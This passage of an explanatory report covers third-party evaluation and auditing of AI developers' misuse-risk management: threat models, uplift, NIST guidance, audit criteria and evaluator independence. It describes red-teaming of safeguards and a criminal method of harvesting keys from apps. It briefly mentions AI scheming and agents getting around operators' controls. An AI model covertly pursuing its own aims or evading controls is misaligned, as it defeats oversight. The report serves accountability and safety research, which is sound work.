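# Third-party evaluation and auditing of how AI developers manage misuse risk

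## What misuse risk is and why outsiders check it

A foundation model, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people can put to many uses. People can use the same model to draft a student essay or a fraudulent email, so developers (the companies that train these models and decide on their release) publish statements about how much their models would help criminals, terrorists or hostile states, and how well their safeguards prevent it. In third-party evaluation and auditing, people outside the company check those statements.

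*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of risk, which are misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves harmfully without anyone wanting it to. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs, come from wide deployment across society. Misuse risk is the chance of deliberate harm weighted by its severity. Voice-clone scams are happening now and may cost a family its savings. Developers still spend much of their testing effort on AI-assisted biological attacks, because such an attack, though it may never happen, could be so much worse.

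The evidence of misuse is stronger in some domains than in others. Cyberattacks are well documented. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Individual cases of fraud are also well documented, but there are no good figures on how common it is, partly because victims are embarrassed to report it. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Most victims of sexual abuse imagery are women and girls. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. For influence operations, which use AI-written content to shift people's beliefs, the laboratory evidence is stronger than the field evidence. The evidence is least certain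 for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, and it is unclear how much the need for materials and equipment still prevents people from doing so.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes the steps from attacker to harm in a case involving people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for keeping it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched the code for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Working keys gave access to companies' systems. Such operators usually copied the customer database first, then threatened to publish it unless the company paid.

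Criminals did all of this before AI, so evaluators try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. A related measure, marginal risk, is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other companies' models, already allow. A model may give a novice a great deal of uplift over a search engine but add little marginal risk if a rival's model already gives the same help.

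### How a developer handles the risk

Many leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure as an assessment of the model's capabilities followed, if those cross a threshold, by an assessment of the measures against misuse. NIST AI 800-1, a guidance document from the US standards agency, covers similar material. In full, the procedure has six steps, and an outsider can check something at each.

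| Step | What the developer does | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | States who might misuse the model, for what, with what resources and by what steps | Whether a plausible attacker or route is missing |
| Capability test | Measures whether the model can help with the steps where such people now get stuck, and compares the result with a threshold | Whether the test captures that help or only textbook knowledge; whether a rerun gives the same result |
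| Safeguards | Adds trained refusals, filters, account checks, monitoring or bans | Whether they hold when skilled people attack them |
| Residual risk | Judges how much misuse risk remains with the safeguards in place, and whether to accept it | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |
| Release | Decides who gets the model and in what form | Whether the company kept to its own framework; whether the released version is the one that testers saw |
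| Monitoring | Watches for misuse and repairs safeguards | Whether earlier findings survive model updates and real incidents |

For biological weapons, the threat model might describe someone without laboratory training who wants to grow a pathogen, and name the points at which such people usually fail. The capability test then has to cover those points. If it asks only for facts that any microbiology student knows, neither a high score nor a low one means much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk without rigorous modelling of the paths to harm.

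Judging residual risk is the least mechanical step. Some developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Some define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. This is a marginal risk standard, and it can slip if everyone's models become more dangerous together.

Outsiders can see some of the six steps better than others. Anyone with an account can attack the safeguards of a public product. But developers withhold the details of their threat models for biological weapons, for fear that the details would help someone build one. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations so far have also given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards and practices are good enough.

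### Who counts as an outsider

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three conventional kinds of check on algorithms. In a first-party check, a company examines its own products. In a second-party check, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that the product meets the contract, as a police force might before buying facial recognition. In a third-party check, an independent body does the checking, typically against existing standards.

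Consultants paid by the developer don't fit neatly into this scheme. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call this work third-party, while others would say that the payment stops it from being external oversight. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the organisation under audit hires them for a fee, and "third-party" if it does not. AI companies use "third party" more loosely, for any organisation outside the developer, whoever pays. That is now the common usage, so the label doesn't show whether an auditor is independent.

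Evaluators and auditors also do different work, although one organisation may do both. A third-party evaluator tests a model or its safeguards and reports the results. An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. Suppose a company says its filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents. An evaluator would try to get past the filter. An auditor might use that result, but would also check whether the filter runs on every product, who can switch it off, and whether managers followed the company's policy when they approved the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for such audits, calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to state their confidence using four AI Assurance Levels.

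Even a strict audit may establish less than readers assume, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance, which is whether the company does what it promised in its framework, from adequacy, which is whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable.

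The field is small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Seven names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for testing how much AI research models can do on their own.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology.
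- Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, so its work lies mostly outside misuse.
- Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of AI companies should run and is the home of *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author.
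- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government before and after release, with chemical, biological and cyber misuse among its priorities.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart and has also tested models before release.

Consulting firms have begun to join them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the AI developer with much the same access as an employee.

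### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three functions. Confirmation means examining the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and its reasoning from results to conclusion. Robustness means testing the same safety claim in a different way, with the outsider's own tests or with attacks on the safeguards that a malicious user might try. Supplementation means providing skills or staff that the developer lacks, as when biosecurity specialists design a test that the company's engineers could not.

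This is the developers' own account, and it reflects their perspective. Developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate", choose when and how deeply those outsiders check, and share only the minimum information necessary. The Forum leaves broader auditing out of its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria, which is nearly the reverse. The third function also deserves some suspicion when a company cites it in publicity, because a specialist who helps build the developer's test does useful work but doesn't check anyone's claims.

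Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, divides the field differently. In his notes on third-party risk assessment, he most often distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. A team generates facts when it attacks a misuse filter, and analyses evidence when it judges whether the company's documents justify a release, relying mostly on facts the company supplied. Shlegeris thinks the skills are so different that it isn't obvious any one organisation should do both, and he finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* treat them as one activity.

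His other distinctions matter just as much to anyone commissioning an assessment. Some assessors use private evidence to reach a public conclusion that readers must take on trust, while others use only public evidence. Some assess whether today's risk is under control, and others whether the company is preparing for greater risks. An assessor must also decide what to do when a company discloses little. A low score penalises secrecy, but people who know more may then dismiss the rating. Roughly this happened when the rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security and some Google DeepMind staff found its ratings less credible as a result. Rankings put pressure on the companies that score worst, but they also make every company warier of sharing information. METR and UK AISI produce new evidence about present models by testing them for dangerous capabilities, while the nonprofit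 SaferAI rates companies' risk management by analysing existing evidence about their preparedness. Both kinds of work are called third-party assessment, but a good result on one implies almost nothing about the other.

### Who answers to whom

Whether a test makes a developer accountable depends on who can question the developer about it and what consequences may follow. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition has since been used more widely. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, divides the relation into five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications)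 and requires all five for accountability to exist.

A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards, provides transparency. Bovens is explicit that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what the developer discloses. Inviting an evaluator to test the model and report back to the company adds scrutiny. A voluntary invitation does not rule out accountability, since Bovens counts self-imposed duties such as voluntary audits. But if the company can shelve a bad finding without anyone else learning of it, the evaluation serves as advice rather than accountability, because the company need not face any consequences.

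An evaluator does not need the power to punish. Ombudsmen and audit offices expose mismanagement that they cannot correct, and leave it to parliament to press for change. An AI evaluator could work in the same way if a regulator, a board or a large customer reads the findings and can act on them. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the leading companies currently control most of what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees, so the practice depends on their goodwill. The law is starting to require outside checks. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits covering catastrophic risk.

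### The case for outside checks, and against leaning on them

Outsiders check misuse risk partly because developers have a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough also earns money by releasing it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Publishing everything would not solve this, because a full description of a filter would help people get around it. Someone therefore has to review the confidential evidence in private and report a conclusion that everyone else can use. Developers also lack some of the expertise. Few of them employ many people who know how weapons programmes fail, and the most relevant knowledge may be classified. Outsiders are also less prone to groupthink, and employees sometimes tell them things they have not told their own management.

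There is some evidence that the checks work. UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems before several releases, and the developers then fixed them. However, these cases don't show how many problems the outsiders missed.

But reviews are costly and can leak sensitive information. Developers must pay the fee and give up the time of engineers, lawyers and senior managers. Part of the cost is fixed, so it burdens small developers most. Thieves can also get in through reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's customer data. Other industries manage these risks by logging what reviewers open and splitting up their access, and Homewood and colleagues think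 that reviews may improve security on balance.

The false comfort that a good test result can give is harder to manage. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate" under a civil liberties group's test method while it faced legal action over how it had collected people's faces, which the accuracy score had no bearing on. False comfort is more dangerous with misuse because attackers adapt. A small team attacks the safeguards for a week or two before release, but anyone can try afterwards, and the Frontier Model Forum itself concedes that the most dangerous methods of attack may come to light only then. UK AISI judged the science too young for its tests to certify any system as safe, and evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 still said that results may mean little outside the settings of the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)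 finds little consensus on protocols, scope, or how to disclose results and act on them, so clean reports on two models may rest on very different amounts of testing.

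## Choosing the standards to audit against

To judge whether a company manages misuse risk well, an auditor needs audit criteria, which are requirements precise enough that evidence can show whether the company meets them. Without criteria, two competent auditors could read the same filter logs, reach opposite conclusions, and have no way to resolve the disagreement. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. But NPR reported that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules to work from. Whoever commissions an audit therefore has to choose the criteria, and that choice can determine the result before testing starts.

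### Where criteria can come from

The developer's own safety framework is the easiest standard to start with. It fits the company's models, staff probably keep records under it already, and managers can hardly object to commitments they published. But the company also chose how demanding those commitments are. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. A model that helps with nine steps out of ten stays below the threshold, even if a novice could look up the tenth in a library, and the auditor would have to report that the company complied. The company can also change the threshold before its next model, which is a good reason to give auditors the freedom over criteria that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

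Official guidance has the advantage that the developer didn't write it, and governments can draw on classified weapons knowledge that companies lack. But guidance is usually voluntary and has to suit many companies, so it tends to contain suggestions to "consider" a measure rather than firm requirements that an auditor can check.

Developers can't decline a standard set by law, but legislators write in general terms, so the auditor still has to supply the detail. For instance, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but someone must still decide how much of each is enough.

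Evaluators have begun to write standards too. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. Working evaluators know where others take shortcuts. However, AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, so an evaluation could meet the whole standard and still find that the model is very dangerous. Evaluators also have their own interests, since they need developers' goodwill to get access and earn money when standards call for more evaluation.

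An auditor will probably have to combine these sources. The company's framework can serve as a minimum, because the company has already accepted it. The auditor can then check outside guidance for what the framework leaves out.

### What NIST AI 800-1 asks of developers

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is official guidance that deals almost entirely with misuse. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, released it in January 2025 as the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1. "Dual-use" models here are those that perform well at tasks that could seriously threaten public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The draft covers weapons, cyberattacks, and harms that are already common, such as sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people.

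NIST sets seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of deploying the model.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

Work on threat models starts before training. NIST asks the developer to look at similar models already in use, forecast what the new one will be able to do, and write "threat profiles", which are threat models that also state how much the AI model would matter to each task. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a state would use an automated search for software flaws in different ways. The developer then estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. NIST also suggests keeping a record that compares past risk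 predictions with what later happened. An auditor should ask for that record early, because if a company has repeatedly underestimated its models, there is good reason to doubt its next estimate.

To measure misuse risk, NIST recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, the developer should move to slower, more precise tests. Testers should try to get the best performance from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should account for that difference when interpreting the results.

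The advice on safeguards is more exacting. NIST wants a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to try to misuse the model in realistic conditions. Often the team can't attempt the real crime, so it attempts a substitute task, which NIST says should be at least as easy as the real thing. If the team fails at something easier than building a weapon, the weapon is probably out of its reach too, whereas failing at something harder shows little. NIST also wants the developer to compare the team's skill, time and money with a real attacker's and to make up any shortfall, for instance by giving the team extra access or breaking the task into pieces. When choosing members, NIST says to consider, among other things, how independent they are from the developer and whether they have any incentive to fail.

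For disclosure, NIST lists the records that would show whether a developer followed each practice. For a red-team exercise, the list includes the goal, the team's expertise, and the time, resources and access the team had. A developer may share sensitive details only with national security authorities. These lists may be the most useful part of the draft for an auditor, who can copy them almost word for word into a request for documents.

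NIST says that outside evaluators and auditors complement developers' own work and help keep developers accountable. It also wants them to help define standards, make audits more reliable and find ways to use evidence of real harm in risk assessments. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require developers to give outsiders access.

NIST's draft has a serious gap as a set of audit criteria because it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. It asks them to weigh risk against their own "organizational risk tolerances" and to justify why their planned safeguards are adequate. A company could follow the recommendations carefully and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

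### Comments on the draft, and its status

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, which NIST published in July 2024. In *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), the research organisation RAND asked for more detailed recommendations on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which pay people who find flaws. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

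NIST announced changes to its guidelines in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It added long appendices on measurement, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse. It also put more weight on marginal risk and adapted the guidelines for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The emphasis on marginal risk is probably the change that matters most to an auditor, because a marginal-risk standard loosens as competitors' models get more dangerous. An auditor who uses NIST's test should therefore record which tools count as the baseline, and on what date, and require the developer to justify any change to the list.

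The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft also lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which it cites, five days after the draft came out. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, ExecutiveGov reports, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST has moved on to other subjects, including the statistics of model evaluations and, in October 2026, incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls without being told to. An auditor can still use the second draft as a statement of good practice, but should cite it by version and date and shouldn't describe it as a federal standard.

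### What the international network asks for, and what it leaves out

Governments have since agreed on a narrower document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In July 2026 it finished *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. In these tests, software (often another language model) grades the model's answers.

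The Network wants evaluators to decide why they are testing and define exactly what they mean to measure before they choose a test, so that they don't mistake a test of textbook virology for a test of practical help to a novice. Next, evaluators look through the available tests, read some of the questions themselves if they can, and check whether the difficulty is right and whether the model may have seen the questions in training.

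When evaluators compare models, they should grade every model's answers in the same way. If the aim is to find the most that each model can do, they may adapt the prompts as long as they record each change and its effect, because a prompt that suits one model and confuses another gives a misleading comparison. They should also check the automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The Network warns that automation makes it tempting to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what evaluators wanted to know.

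Auditors can readily turn all of this into criteria for the quality of test evidence. For example, they can ask the yes-or-no question of whether anyone compared the grader with human judges.

For misuse, however, the guide's exclusions matter at least as much as its advice. The Network leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps real people, tests of AI agents, assessments that need a specialist's judgement, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed the guide could run a sound multiple-choice test in biology and still have no guidance on whether the company's filter works or what the score implies about the risk of an attack. The Network points to other publications on some of these subjects and may cover them itself later.

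This is partly because the science isn't settled. The UK institute AISI, the Network's coordinator in 2026, said the members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but have not yet agreed how. A system is the model plus its filters, tools and account checks, and most safeguards against misuse are in those added parts. Kalkar and colleagues cite a similar observation that emerging standards mostly address how models behave and neglect how whole systems interact and what results.

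### Asking the practitioners

Criteria can also come from asking a broad group of people what they can agree on. Evals-Consensus, an initiative on evaluation practice, did this with a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, panellists answer a questionnaire, see a summary of what the others said, and then answer again, usually without knowing who said what. This keeps the most senior or outspoken panellist from dominating. According to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, an issue of a monthly newsletter on the field, the organisers sought panellists from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and registered their protocol in advance. Registration makes it harder to change the threshold for agreement after seeing the answers.

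*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews published evaluation practices, and the questions seem to have come from that review. Two reviewers worked on each step. The paper acknowledges that the review relied on highly cited work, so it may have missed newer or less popular views, and that much of it depended on judgement.

Evals-Consensus published its first guidance by June 2026, after the Delphi and a public consultation. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results, and that people and organisations around the world signed a statement in support. This gives it a broader base than a single company or government has. But a Delphi tends to keep the items that nearly everyone accepts and drop those that would require somebody to spend money or time. An auditor should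 treat the agreed items as the least that a competent evaluator does, and look among the rejected ones for stricter criteria. For example, developers and evaluators could easily disagree about requirements to let outsiders check a test before anyone relies on it.

### Turning a claim into criteria

Whichever of these sources they use, auditors still have to turn a company's claims into something testable. For example, the claim "we have strong protections against biological misuse" doesn't specify the attacker, the products or the protections, and it leaves "strong" undefined. An auditor might replace it with three criteria, on resistance to attack, coverage of products and speed of response. The numbers below are illustrative. In a real audit, they should be based on the threat model.

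| Criterion | Measure | Threshold | Evidence that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance: the safeguards withstand skilled attackers | Of 20 secret questions about steps where novices usually fail, how many the red team's best attack gets the model to answer usefully | No more than one, after 400 hours of work by a team that includes biologists | Full transcripts, graded by outside biologists; records showing that the team attacked the released version |
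| Coverage: the biological filter runs wherever customers can reach the model | Share of access routes, including apps, the developer interface and cloud partners, on which the filter checks requests | Every route, except for named accounts that a manager exempted in writing | Harmless marked requests that the auditor sends by each route and then looks for in the filter's logs; the list of exemptions |
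| Response: staff act on serious warnings | Time from the filter's alert to a recorded human decision about the account | Within 24 hours in at least 95% of cases | A random sample of alerts that the auditor draws from the full log; alerts that the auditor triggers from test accounts |

An auditor can use ordinary statistics to test whether staff handle alerts on time. Suppose the true share handled on time is only 95%. The chance that 59 alerts drawn at random were all on time is then 0.95 to the power of 59, just under 5%. If the share is lower, the chance is smaller still. So if the auditor draws 59 alerts and finds no late ones, she can say with 95% confidence that the company meets the 95% threshold. If one is late, she needs a larger sample.

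The same reasoning doesn't work for resistance, because attackers search for a method that works and share it, rather than picking one at random. If a red team fails for 400 hours, the auditor should report only that this team, with these skills, didn't find a way in. Coverage is different again, because a single unfiltered route is enough for an attacker and enough to fail the criterion.

A company could also meet all three criteria while thieves copy the model's weights and run the model without a filter. The original claim was about "protections" in general, so the auditor has to either add a criterion on theft or state that the audit didn't cover theft.

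### How standards go wrong

An audit can become a box-ticking exercise when a criterion requires an activity rather than a result. Two junior employees could satisfy "The developer red-teams its safeguards" in an afternoon. Precise criteria can be gamed, because a company that knows exactly what the auditor will measure can prepare for only that. If an audit used 20 biology questions and they leaked, engineers could block those 20 without restricting the rest of the subject. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect criteria against such gaming. That means publishing what the audit measures and how strict it is, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them between audits.

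Standards also go out of date quickly in AI. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of evaluation researchers, examined 60 benchmarks that major developers use in their technical reports. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Older tests and tests with fewer questions were more saturated. Keeping the questions private gave no robust protection against saturation, although it can still stop a model from memorising the answers. A criterion that names a benchmark and a passing score may therefore be useless within a year or two. It's safer to define the criterion by an ability, such as helping a novice past a given laboratory step, and let the auditor choose the best current test of it.

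The companies being audited often help to write the standards, and this is the hardest problem to fix from inside an audit. In its first *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum set out to document early best practices across its member firms. Those firms have run many such evaluations, so their experience is useful, but a list of what they already do is unlikely to include anything that none of them wants to do. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

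Auditors have little control over who sat on a drafting committee, but they can find out who did. This is fairly easy for NIST AI 800-1 because NIST collected comments through a public government website and published both drafts. An auditor can compare the drafts with each company's comments and restore to the audit criteria any requirement that seems to have been removed for the developers' convenience.

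## Making the evaluator independent

Precise criteria are of little use if the evaluator is afraid to report that a company fails them. An evaluator who expects to lose money, access or friends over a bad report can avoid writing one without lying. For example, she can stop attacking a filter a day early, or describe a successful attack as unlikely in practice. Most readers never see the evidence, so they can't catch this and have to judge her by her incentives.

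METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a sensible test. Staff describe every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable person with no ties to METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading the description. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) adopts the same test and suggests that much of the field fails it. Even an honest evaluator can fail it. That may be unfair to her, but an audit is meant to give other people a conclusion they can rely on.

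### Where the pressure comes from

The clearest conflict of interest arises when the audited company pays the auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. It also cites the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, so a harsh audit would have risked that income as well as the audit fee.

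Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has both problems. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the embedded evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and will test safeguards and assess whether models act in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this directly. NPR reported that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. If Faculty's staff reported that criminals could easily get past Claude's safeguards, they would be criticising a product that their parent company promotes. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which didn't address the conflict, and Anthropic didn't respond. Faculty has much the same reason to be lenient with Anthropic as Andersen had with Enron, though none of this shows that it will be. Anthropic says that urgency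 justifies direct payment, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Evaluators who refuse fees still need the company to let them test its next model. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its use of companies' products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer can benefit from this incentive without threatening anyone, because it can invite a different evaluator next time.

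Friendships and careers also connect evaluators to developers. METR works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some AI company staff, and METR disclosed that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Bak-Coleman describes a revolving door between AI companies, the charities that fund AI safety work and the evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and once worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would indeed exclude many of the people who know how misuse filters work. It would matter less for other parts of the job, because a specialist in pathogens or organised crime can know a great deal about misuse without having worked for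 an AI company.

Nonprofit evaluators can also have financial ties to developers through donations from the developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

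In a more serious accusation, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed in September 2026 that METR ultimately depends on Anthropic shares that belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the charities Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without checking it, and included replies. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. These replies deal with personal enrichment. If Bass is right about where the money comes from, it would still be fair to ask whether a foundation that grows richer as Anthropic does should help to fund Anthropic's evaluator. The donor's influence could work for or against Anthropic, though, because donors who give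 out of fear of AI may welcome an alarming report.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. AEF-1's rules on independence cover control, funding, conflicts of interest and analytic autonomy. Some of the forum's members apply them more strictly than others.

AEF-1 requires that the developer exercise no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but it doesn't forbid payment. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It states in each public report whether it was paid, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of their models). Transluce allows itself paid evaluations if it discloses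 them, but had done none by November 2026.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One item on a checklist is whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, personally or through a spouse or dependant. METR says its own policy balances "required skills and potential bias", which leaves more room to keep a specialist who has a conflict.

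Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing. SecureBio adds some practical protections. It keeps one set of tasks private and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. It gives companies summary statistics instead of results for each task, so that they can't improve the score by fixing only the tasks their models did badly on. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, where appropriate, to stop anyone from taking its findings out of context.

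A contract can still undercut such principles. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. METR is in the top tier, and Anthropic has given up the right to block its publications. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish, even if they have complete control over what they write. If SecureBio publishes nothing about a Claude model, readers can't tell whether it had nothing to add or lacked permission. Anyone who relies on an evaluator's independence should ask to see the contract as well as the policy.

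### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation groups. They set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and make no reward depend on their findings.
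2. **Differing views.** Companies embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with employees.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies can delay or remove only narrow categories of sensitive information.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on after an unflattering report.
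5. **Access.** Evaluators see and use what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk candidly to staff one to one.

Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools appears to breach the first condition, if that work is large enough to count as "significant". OpenAI's embedded assessors may fall short too, since Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams.

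The signatories don't object to a developer paying its evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. But a company can pay a flat fee, receive a damning report, and decline to renew the contract, which makes the next fee depend on the findings without any written agreement to that effect. The signatories call for secure funding in the fourth condition to prevent this, but they don't specify who should provide the money.

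### The gaps in AEF-1

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has glaring loopholes and ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. The standard has about 19 pages and 39 references, nearly all of them on AI, whereas the main international committee of medical journal editors covers conflicts of interest in about a page.

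His best-documented objection concerns jobs. AEF-1 asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, and has no look-back period. Someone who resigned last month, has just finished a consulting contract, or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

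- METR's assessment of Anthropic before its planned stock market listing involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and his recent job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
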